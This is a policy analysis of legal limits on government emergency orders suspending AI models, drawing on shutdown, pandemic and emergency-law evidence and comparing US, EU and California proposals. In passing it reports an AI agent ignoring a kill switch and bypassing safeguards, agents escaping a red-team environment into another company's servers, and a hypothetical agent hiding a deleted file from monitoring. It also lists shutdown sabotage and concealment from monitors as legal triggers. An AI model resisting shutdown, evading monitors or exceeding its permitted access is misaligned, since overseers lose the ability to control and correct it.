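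The 15-day limit is easy to evade because it applies to each order, not to the total length of a shutdown. During the July 2026 protests in Delhi, the government issued seven orders in six days, each for a day or less, according to Hindustan Times' *Delhi sees its longest internet shutdown during students protest* (2026). In Manipur state, successive short orders kept mobile internet off for most of seven months in 2023.

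### Six days without Telegram

India also used a different law to switch off a single service. On June 16, 2026, four days after the order against Fable 5, the government ordered Telegram, a messaging app with about 150 million accounts in India, to go offline there within an hour. The order also required the company to turn off message editing until June 30. The government wanted to protect a medical entrance exam that about 2.2 million students were to sit on June 21. *India’s Telegram Ban Was Temporary. The Power Behind It Is Not* (Gupta, 2026) reports that Telegram had already disabled 900 of the 1,300 links the government had complained about.

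This order was in some ways better than the one against Anthropic. It had an end date of June 22, the exam agency announced the reason for it, a committee heard Telegram the next day, and the Delhi High Court gave its judgment before the exam. But the text of the order was secret, and the block affected roughly 68 accounts for every candidate. The court upheld it as a narrow and temporary response to an emergency. The fixed end date limited how long the block lasted but not how broad it was, and may even have helped the government defend its breadth.

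### Strict and mild measures in the pandemic

Pandemic researchers often asked how much a strict measure adds to milder ones, which is also the right question to ask about fully suspending access to AI systems. Brauner and colleagues (2021) modelled the spread of Covid in 41 countries during the first wave. They estimated that limiting gatherings to ten people cut transmission by 42%, closing schools and universities by 38%, and closing most non-essential businesses by 27%. They estimated that adding a stay-at-home order to such measures reduced transmission by only a further 13%.

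Flaxman and colleagues at Imperial College London had earlier used a model to attribute most of the fall in transmission in 11 European countries to lockdowns. But those countries introduced several measures within days of each other, which makes it hard to tell which one worked. Bendavid and colleagues (2021) compared eight countries that had strict orders with Sweden and South Korea, which did not, and found no clear extra benefit from the strict orders. This comparison is also limited, because South Korea used extensive testing and contact tracing instead of strict orders. Its milder restrictions may have worked because the government had prepared this alternative.

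During the pandemic, people also changed their behaviour without orders. Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson used phone-location data to compare businesses on either side of US county and state borders with different rules. Visits fell by 60%, but legal restrictions explained only 7 percentage points of the fall. This finding doesn't apply well to AI, because frightened people avoid crowded shops to protect themselves but have no similar reason to stop using a chatbot that a stranger might misuse. An AI restriction would therefore cause most of the loss of access that followed it, and most of the resulting harm.

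In November 2025 the UK's official Covid inquiry cited modelling estimating that a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England's first wave, nearly half the total. The inquiry also thought that a lockdown might have been shorter, or unnecessary, if the government had introduced milder restrictions sooner. Early action helps because infections grow exponentially. If they double every three and a half days, a week's delay quadruples them. The danger from a jailbreak may also grow quickly for a few days as people share it, but a computer attack does not turn its victims into attackers. The pandemic evidence therefore supports quick restrictions more strongly than broad ones.

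Chang and colleagues (2021) used the movements of 98 million Americans to model COVID-19 infections in ten metropolitan areas. In Chicago, a tenth of the places people visited accounted for 85% of the predicted infections at such places. Limiting every place to 20% of its maximum occupancy would have prevented more than 80% of new infections while reducing visits by only 42%, because the limit mainly affected crowded hours. The equivalent for AI would be to limit the few functions or patterns of use that carry most of the risk, though regulators can identify crowded restaurants more easily than malicious requests.

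Engzell, Frey and Verhagen (2021) compared Dutch primary-school pupils' test results before and after an eight-week school closure during the pandemic. Pupils lost about a fifth of a school year's learning, roughly the length of the closure, and the loss was up to 60% larger for children whose parents had little education. The Netherlands had a short closure and excellent home internet, so losses elsewhere were probably greater. An AI suspension would take away much less than a school closure, but it would probably also hurt poorer pupils more where wealthier families can pay for a substitute, such as a private tutor.

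### Emergencies that stay in force

In 1973 a US Senate committee found that four national emergencies were still in force, the oldest dating from the banking crisis of 1933. Congress responded in 1976 with the National Emergencies Act. An emergency now ends after a year unless the president renews it, and each house of Congress is supposed to consider every six months whether to end it.

The reform has not kept emergencies short. By late 2025 presidents had declared about 90 emergencies under the act, and roughly 50 of them were still in force. President Carter declared the oldest in November 1979, when he froze Iranian government assets during the hostage crisis. The hostages came home in January 1981, but every president since has renewed the emergency.

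The annual deadline does little because the president, who holds the emergency powers, also decides whether to renew them. Congress has mostly ignored its duty to consider every six months whether to end an emergency. It could originally end one without the president's agreement, but after a 1983 Supreme Court ruling it needed a resolution that the president can veto. In 2019 both houses voted to end President Trump's emergency on the southern border, and he vetoed the resolution.

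However, the burden on the public is smaller than the number of open emergencies suggests, because most of them support economic sanctions against foreign governments, groups or individuals. A dispute with Iran can last 47 years without US officials abusing their powers. The number is better evidence that officials seldom give up a power they can renew on their own.

One of these emergencies is closely connected to the June order. The law behind US export controls expired in August 2001, but President Bush declared a national emergency, which let him continue the controls under another power. His successors renewed the emergency each year, and Congress did not pass a lasting replacement for the law, the Export Control Reform Act, until 2018.

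In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs argued that some emergency controls outlast the crisis that prompted them. In a crisis the public demands action, and officials prefer controls to taxes because the cost of a control is harder to see. When the crisis ends, the government removes many of the controls but keeps some, because agencies and beneficiaries defend them and the public has become used to them. Higgs called this a ratchet. Legal precedents survive too. Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act in 1917 for the First World War, and President Roosevelt relied on it in 1933 to close the banks in peacetime.

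Higgs drew mainly on the history of the United States, where government also grew for reasons unrelated to any crisis. Many controls did end, including most US rationing and price controls within about two years of the end of the Second World War. His claim seems stronger for government powers than for individual restrictions. The June order lasted 19 days, but in July Kessler could still remind companies of the "tools" his bureau had. Gupta similarly worries less about six days without Telegram than about the court ruling that approved the block.

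### Testing the rules across countries

About nine in ten of the world's constitutions have emergency rules, and Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt have compared them. In *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?* (2018), they found that governments tend to declare emergencies more often where the constitution makes this easy. In *Emergencies: On the Misuse of Government Powers* (2022), they found that natural disasters of similar severity killed more people in countries whose constitutions gave the executive greater emergency powers. They think the most likely explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power. But countries with weak institutions may both give their leaders more power and respond badly to disasters, and statistical controls can only partly separate the effect of weak institutions from that of emergency powers.

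Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney (2021) studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that democracy was 75% more likely to decline in years with a state of emergency. This may partly be because leaders who already want to weaken democracy have a reason to declare emergencies. During the pandemic, Amanda Edgell and colleagues (2021) recorded violations of democratic standards, including emergency measures without a time limit, in 144 countries. Countries with more violations did not have fewer Covid deaths, so there is little sign that the violations saved lives.

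These studies examine how easily a government can declare an emergency and what powers it gains. They provide little direct evidence about sunset clauses. The best evidence on those clauses comes from individual cases.

| Measure | Limit | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Britain's Prevention of Terrorism Act, 1974 | Six months unless Parliament renewed it | Parliament kept successive versions until a permanent law replaced them in 2001 |
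| US Patriot Act, 2001 | 16 surveillance provisions expired after four years | Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006 |
| Britain's 28-day detention of terrorism suspects, 2006 | A yearly vote | The power lapsed in 2011 |
| France's state of emergency, 2015 | 12 days, then a new law for each extension | It ended after two years, when ordinary law absorbed several of its powers |
| Norway's coronavirus act, 2020 | One month | Parliament extended it once, and it lapsed after two months |
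| Spain's first Covid state of alarm, 2020 | 15 days, then a vote on each extension | It ended after 14 weeks and six extensions |

The measures that ended were ones governments no longer needed. British police had not held a suspect for more than 14 days since 2007, so the government gave up little when it let the 28-day limit lapse. Norway's first wave of Covid was over by the time its act expired. Terrorism does not end on a clear date, and powers against it tended to become permanent despite their deadlines. The danger from AI misuse may also have no clear end, although it is easier to declare a single jailbreak fixed.

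Spain's two pandemic states of alarm also allow a comparison of short and long renewal terms within one country. In the spring of 2020, the government had to win a new vote in parliament every 15 days, and support weakened over time. That autumn, parliament approved a single six-month extension of a second state of alarm, which expired in May 2021. The Constitutional Court later ruled the extension unconstitutional, partly because it had left parliament without effective control. The longer term does not fully explain why the second state of alarm lasted longer, because the second wave of infections continued through the winter.

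### Which limits seem to work

The most consistent finding is that a deadline shortens a restriction only if someone other than the official who imposed it must agree to continue it. Spain and Norway required such agreement through votes, whereas US presidents could renew measures themselves and Indian officials could issue successive orders, so measures there could continue for as long as officials wanted. But this finding rests on a handful of countries, and two of the best cases concern a disease that was receding at the time. Requiring an independent vote also doesn't guarantee that restrictions will end sooner, since the French and British parliaments repeatedly renewed emergency powers.

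The evidence for publishing orders is weaker but easier to interpret. In West Bengal, the judges could halt the shutdown because they could read the order. No study shows that publication shortens restrictions, and India's experience suggests that a duty to publish achieves little unless governments face a consequence for ignoring it. An order could, for example, lapse automatically if the government did not publish its reasons within a day or two.

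The pandemic studies provide the best evidence for narrow measures, because they compare many places and measure results. They show that targeted limits can achieve most of what broad ones do, but they don't show that any legal rule leads governments to choose targeted limits. India's 2024 rules require each order to name an area and a type of service, and recent shutdowns in Delhi have been small. But small shutdowns are easier to repeat. Delhi had eight between January and October 2026, the most of any place in India, even as the national total fell to 32, according to NDTV's *8 Times In 10 Months* (2026). Similarly, Bjørnskov and Voigt find that governments declare emergencies more often when it is easier to do so.

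A time limit on AI restrictions would therefore need to count consecutive orders about the same danger as one order. Otherwise, a developer that had fixed a jailbreak could face a new seven-day suspension every week without any single order exceeding the limit.

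## Laws and bills: what limits they set on emergency powers over AI

The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US House of Representatives, contains a similar rule. It would bar the Commerce Secretary from issuing a second provisional order against the same use of a model unless the facts had materially changed. Like most American texts on the subject, it was still a proposal at the start of December 2026. The powers officials could already use had fewer limits.

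### Powers already in force

President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 directs agencies to write a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The order does not let anyone switch off a model, and it states that the framework does not authorise mandatory licences or permits for new models. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export law to require licences for two models that were already available to the public or to partners.

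The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January, appears to be still waiting in the Senate. Its main purpose is to stop Chinese companies from renting restricted US chips in foreign data centres, but it could also make such a letter easier to defend. It would not add a deadline, an exit condition or a hearing for emergencies, and export law already exempts most of the department's decisions from ordinary court review.

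Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Its AI Office can demand documents from a developer, test the model and then ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A developer that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher.

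The Commission faces a looser condition for restricting or recalling a model than for milder measures. It can ask a developer to reduce a risk only if its tests have raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk at EU level, but it can restrict or recall the model if it finds this "necessary and appropriate". General EU law partly fills this gap by requiring every measure to be proportionate and letting the developer challenge it in the EU's courts, which can suspend it while the case continues. The developer normally has at least ten working days to respond before the Commission acts, although in an urgent case the Commission can act first and hear the developer afterwards. The article sets no end date for a restriction and does not require the Commission to state what would end it.

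Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, has a crisis mechanism with better limits, partly because campaigners objected to the first draft. Negotiators added the mechanism in the spring of 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The first draft would have let the Commission declare a crisis and then tell large online platforms to respond. European Digital Rights, Access Now and other groups argued that this would let the Commission declare an EU-wide state of emergency on its own, without a clear time limit.

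Legislators kept the mechanism but restricted it. The Commission now needs a recommendation from a board of national regulators and must publish its decision. Measures can last up to three months, and the Commission can extend them by up to three more if the board recommends it. The platform chooses the specific measures. The definition of a crisis is still broad, covering any extraordinary circumstances that seriously threaten public security or public health in a significant part of the EU. The mechanism applies only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. That would include Grok as a part of X, but probably not a model that businesses reach through an API.

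### Two bills in Congress

Representatives Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, on July 23. In late November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Both bills will lapse if they do not pass before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Members can reintroduce them in the next Congress, when Democrats will control both chambers and Lieu will hold the fourth-highest post among House Democrats.

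The AI Kill Switch Act would give the power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, who would act through the government's cybersecurity agency after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. It covers systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing, if the company offering them earned at least $500 million from them in the previous calendar year. The wording of the revenue test could be a problem, because if it refers to a particular model rather than a company's whole range, the bill would exempt every model in its first calendar year, including Fable 5 in June. The department could change the definition by rule, which it must review every year.

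An order would require a "covered incident" that has already occurred. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu published a print of the bill, dated ten days before its introduction, that lists four kinds:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage.
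- It hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

Only the second kind requires any harm. None of them clearly covers a dangerous jailbreak that nobody has used yet, which is what officials said they found in June.

Under the US AI Kill Switch Act, the ordered action must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, and can range from blocking one account to shutting the system down. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* notes that the company would carry out the order itself, so officials could not shut a system down directly. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records and, where practicable, notify its users. Defying an order could cost it $20 million a day.

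The company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider. If the department did not answer within five days, the request would be treated as refused. The company could also go to a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. But the bill sets no end date for an order and does not require the department to lift one. A shutdown that was lawful when it began could therefore continue for a year after the company had repaired the fault.

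The FRONTIER Act sets much tighter time limits. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and lets the Commerce Secretary act against an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The harm must result from the model helping someone build or release a weapon, committing certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

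For weapons, the help must be "not otherwise publicly available", so the definition includes a test of marginal risk. If Anthropic was right that other public models could do what the jailbroken Fable 5 did, the jailbreak would not have met the definition.

*The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) provides for orders in two stages. The Secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. This order lapses after 45 days at most. A final order requires a written finding with its factual basis and lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding based on current facts. Every order must state the conditions for ending it. The Secretary must lift the order when those conditions are met or the danger has passed, and must answer a developer's request to lift it within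 14 days.

The 45-day provisional period is probably too long for a full suspension. In the earlier example of a jailbreak that worked through ordinary typed text, the best time to lift a full suspension was after 17 days, and the suspension broke even at about 42 days. A suspension lasting the full 45 days would have a net loss of about $70 million, and continuing it through the first final order would raise the loss to about $2.7 billion. The Secretary could avoid this by lifting the order early or by restricting less, since the bill allows orders that cover only certain people, uses or routes of access.

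The bill would also delay court review. A developer can ask the department for a hearing within 10 days, and the department then has 30 days to decide. Except on constitutional claims, no court can review a provisional order until the Secretary issues a final one. A suspension as short as the one in June could therefore end before any judge looked at the evidence for it.

The FRONTIER Act would be the only law under which any federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Any other such order would be unenforceable. This rule seems aimed at letters like the one Anthropic received, but an administration could avoid it by giving another reason, such as use by a foreign army.

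*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a November Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might proceed without Obernolte. The reported changes concern state laws, incident reports and audits, so the emergency section may remain unchanged.

### Whom officials would have to persuade first

Anthropic has written its own bill and shared it with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a threshold much like the FRONTIER Act's, of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage. The main difference is that the Commerce Department could not issue the order itself and would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. No other agency could suspend the model.

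A company that the government had cut off a few months earlier has an obvious interest in requiring a judge's approval, but that requirement need not be slow. Under ordinary federal court rules, a judge can issue a temporary order within hours without hearing the other side. The order expires after 14 days unless the judge extends it for good cause or the other side agrees to an extension. Applied to an AI model, this process would let the government act quickly, then require it to defend its evidence at about the time a full suspension starts to do more harm than good.

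California's proposal would let state officials order a halt before a court reviews the decision. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies how the state could require a "kill switch", two years after he vetoed a bill that included one, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out in mid-November. As UA.News describes the proposal, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control. The order would take effect at once, and the developer could ask a court to block it temporarily.

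The state would have to choose the least restrictive measures sufficient to eliminate the threat. This wording has the same weakness as the necessity step, because officials could reject a classifier that stops 95% of attempts on the grounds that it doesn't eliminate the threat. A better wording would require the least restrictive measure that reduces the danger to an acceptable level.

According to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, the state would step in only in exceptional cases in which the developer could not or would not contain a grave danger itself, and a full shutdown would be the last resort. Applying this condition in June would have meant settling a dispute over whether Anthropic had refused to act, as officials and their allies said it had. To show that the condition was met, officials would need a dated written request and the company's reply, which a court could also examine.

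The report also recommends regular outside tests of whether companies can shut their models down. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* reports a case that suggests these tests matter, in which an OpenAI agent did not respond to a kill switch and bypassed several safeguards before someone stopped it manually. Drills for milder measures would also be useful, because a company that had practised turning off one function could offer officials that choice on the first day of an emergency.

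No bill had been based on the report when it appeared. Legislators could introduce one from December 7, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, and governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to work quickly with them to put "real shutdown authority" into law. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would not clearly stop California from doing so. It would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in transparency, outside audits and incident reports, but it does not list emergency orders, and its rule about exclusive powers binds only federal officials. A developer could therefore face federal and California orders about the same model, with different conditions for lifting each.

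A third bill in Congress, the SAFE AI Act, is at an even earlier stage. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of it on November 19. The bill would combine safety rules for developers with a federal emergency power. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes this power as "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose a serious and immediate danger, and promises due process. States could adopt stronger protections. The sponsors were still asking experts for comments on the text, so the most important limits, such as how long an order lasts and who can renew it, could still change.

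### The texts side by side

| Text | Who may act | Trigger | Measures | Duration | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Secretary of Homeland Security | A covered incident has occurred | From blocking an account to full shutdown | No limit | The department, then an appeals court |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Commerce Secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | Suspension, or limits on certain people, uses or routes | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days | A department hearing, then a court once the order is final |
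| California report (recommendation) | State officials | Compelling evidence of imminent catastrophe or serious risk of losing control | The least restrictive that eliminates the threat | Until the imminent danger passes | A court, with the order in force meanwhile |
| EU AI Act (in force) | European Commission | "Necessary and appropriate" | Restriction, withdrawal or recall | No limit | EU courts |
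| Digital Services Act (in force) | Commission, on a board's recommendation | Serious threat to public security or health | Chosen by the platform | Three months, plus up to three more | EU courts, with reports to the European Parliament |

The Digital Services Act is the only one of the five that clearly requires another body's agreement before officials can extend a measure. In other emergencies, deadlines without that requirement did little. The FRONTIER Act falls in between, because the Secretary who imposed an order decides whether to renew it but must make a new written finding that the danger still exists. The original evidence may be enough for that finding, although a court can overturn an arbitrary renewal.

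Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a shutdown stays in force if officials miss a deadline. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in November, takes the opposite approach for new models. The National Security Agency would have 30 days to examine a model before release, with a possible 30-day extension, and the developer could release it if the government did not finish in time. For a model already in use, the same principle would make an order lapse if officials did not answer an appeal.

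### One model under two bills

Suppose a company's model has 30 million users, 20 million of them outside the United States, and 400 hospitals use it to summarise patients' notes. On a Monday, a university team shows the government a jailbreak that gets the model to write a program for making hospital drug pumps deliver an overdose. No other public tool can do this. Officials think one attack could kill 60 people, but nobody has tried one. The company says a repair will take ten days. The model also meets the size and revenue tests of both bills.

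Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could act on Monday because the feared attack is above the threshold of 50 deaths and the help is not available elsewhere. The order could block only requests about medical device software, so hospitals could keep summarising notes. It would specify the repair needed to end it. If the company finished the repair on day 10 and applied at once, it would have an answer by day 24. The Secretary would have to lift the order if the repair met the stated conditions.

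Under the AI Kill Switch Act, Homeland Security probably could not act on Monday, because none of the listed events would have happened yet. If attackers used the program on Thursday and killed 12 patients, the department could argue that the model had done something its developer did not intend and that at least 10 people had died. It could then order anything from a block on the attackers' accounts to a full shutdown. Once the repair was ready, the department would have no duty to lift the order. The company might have to persuade the court that the order had been unlawful, which would be difficult if the order had been reasonable when the department issued it.

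In a different case, there is no jailbreak, but an agent built on the same model deletes a file by mistake and hides this from the company's monitoring software. Nobody is hurt. Under the AI Kill Switch Act this is a covered incident, because the system concealed an action from a monitoring mechanism. A proportionate response would be small, but the department would decide, at least at first, what counts as proportionate. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could act only with evidence that such behaviour might soon contribute to dozens of deaths or $1 billion of damage.

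Each bill therefore covers a case that the other does not. The AI Kill Switch Act covers systems that misbehave, but officials mostly cannot use it against human misuse until the misuse has happened. The FRONTIER Act can be used to prevent misuse, but it does not cover warning signs that fall short of a catastrophe. A sensible combination would let officials order an investigation or a limit on one function after an act of concealment, and reserve suspension for the kind of danger the FRONTIER Act covers.

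### Broad discretion or defined triggers

The breach of Hugging Face is a good argument for broad discretion. Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach, but the bill's definition of a covered incident excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast notes that the breach began in such a test, involving an unreleased OpenAI model. Government lawyers could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that the agents had left that environment when they entered another company's servers. They might win, but the argument would take up the first hours of an emergency.

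If legislators could not write a definition that clearly fits the current event, they are unlikely to write one that fits events nobody has imagined. Numerical thresholds can also become outdated. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, generally sets its threshold for advanced systems at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. A small model that is unusually good at hacking might fall below both thresholds.

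The case for defined triggers rests mostly on how officials use vague powers. In June the government gave several aims for one order, did not restrict other companies' models, and then reminded the industry that it had "tools". If the law lists triggers, a judge can check the facts against them, and a developer can prepare the narrow measures it is most likely to need. Investors and customers can also guess which events would lead to a suspension. This might reduce the kind of fear that seems to have hurt Italian companies in 2023.

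Triggers can be set too high. Baker Botts observes that none of the incidents AI companies have disclosed caused $1 billion of damage or widespread deaths. The threshold in Anthropic's draft could still be met, because the draft concerns what a model might soon do, but officials would always have to rely on a forecast. Neither the draft as Baker Botts describes it nor the summary of the FRONTIER Act attaches a probability to words like "foreseeable", so it is unclear whether a 1% chance of 60 deaths would be enough.

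The two sides disagree less than they seem to if more disruptive measures require stronger evidence. Officials could then limit one function for three days on reasonable suspicion, even for events not on any list. To suspend a whole model for three months, they would need a defined danger, tested evidence and someone else's consent. The FRONTIER Act partly follows this approach, since it requires less evidence for a provisional order than for a final one. But it lets the Secretary order a full 45-day suspension under the weaker standard, and seven or 14 days would be easier to defend.

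The developer also needs to be able to meet the exit condition. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would halt work on advanced systems until a new federal department was fully staffed and had written its safety rules. The pause applies to development, so it would not cut off existing users, but a developer could not shorten it by making its systems safer. Its length would depend on hiring, and Congress could extend it for years by refusing to fund the department. The equivalent in an emergency order would be a suspension that lasts until the government has strengthened its own computers.

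### What the texts leave out

Neither the two House bills nor the two EU laws require officials to exempt essential uses. The AI Kill Switch Act comes closest, because the department would have to consider, when writing its rules on shutdown capability, whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure and whether services could move to a backup or an earlier version of the model. But this duty applies to the general rules, not to individual orders. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary leave hospitals connected but would not require the Secretary to consider them. It would be better to make exemption the default for organisations that the developer has verified in advance, and to require officials to give a reason for removing it.

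None of the four compensates users. In the United States the government is largely immune from claims over policy judgements of this kind, and in the EU someone who sues an institution must normally show a sufficiently serious breach of the law. A clinic that lost its translation tool to a justified order would get nothing under either system. Most users would benefit more from access to an earlier version of the model, which the AI Kill Switch Act mentions, than from a payment a year later, so a bill could require that access whenever the earlier version is safe.

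Users would also have trouble being heard. The AI Kill Switch Act would let only the company ask for reconsideration, and the FRONTIER Act would let only the developer request a hearing or apply to end an order. A customer such as Legion LegalTech might be able to sue once an order became final, but by then the order could be 45 days old. In the EU, a user challenging an order addressed to a developer would have to show that it concerned them directly and individually, which few could do. A company that wants to stay on good terms with its regulator may not argue its customers' case very hard. Officials could at least accept written statements from users before each renewal.

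People abroad have the least protection. The AI Kill Switch Act would require the company to notify its users wherever they live, if practicable, and this seems to be the only duty to foreign users in either American bill. The FRONTIER Act allows limits on "categories of persons", so a Secretary could again exclude everyone who is not a US citizen, as long as the written finding explained the danger. The EU's power over models applies only within its own market, so an EU order probably would not cut off users elsewhere.

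In the drug-pump example, the two-thirds of users who live abroad could lose the model without any official having to consider their losses. A US law could require a separate finding on what excluding them adds to safety. It could also keep access open for allied government testers such as the UK's AISI.
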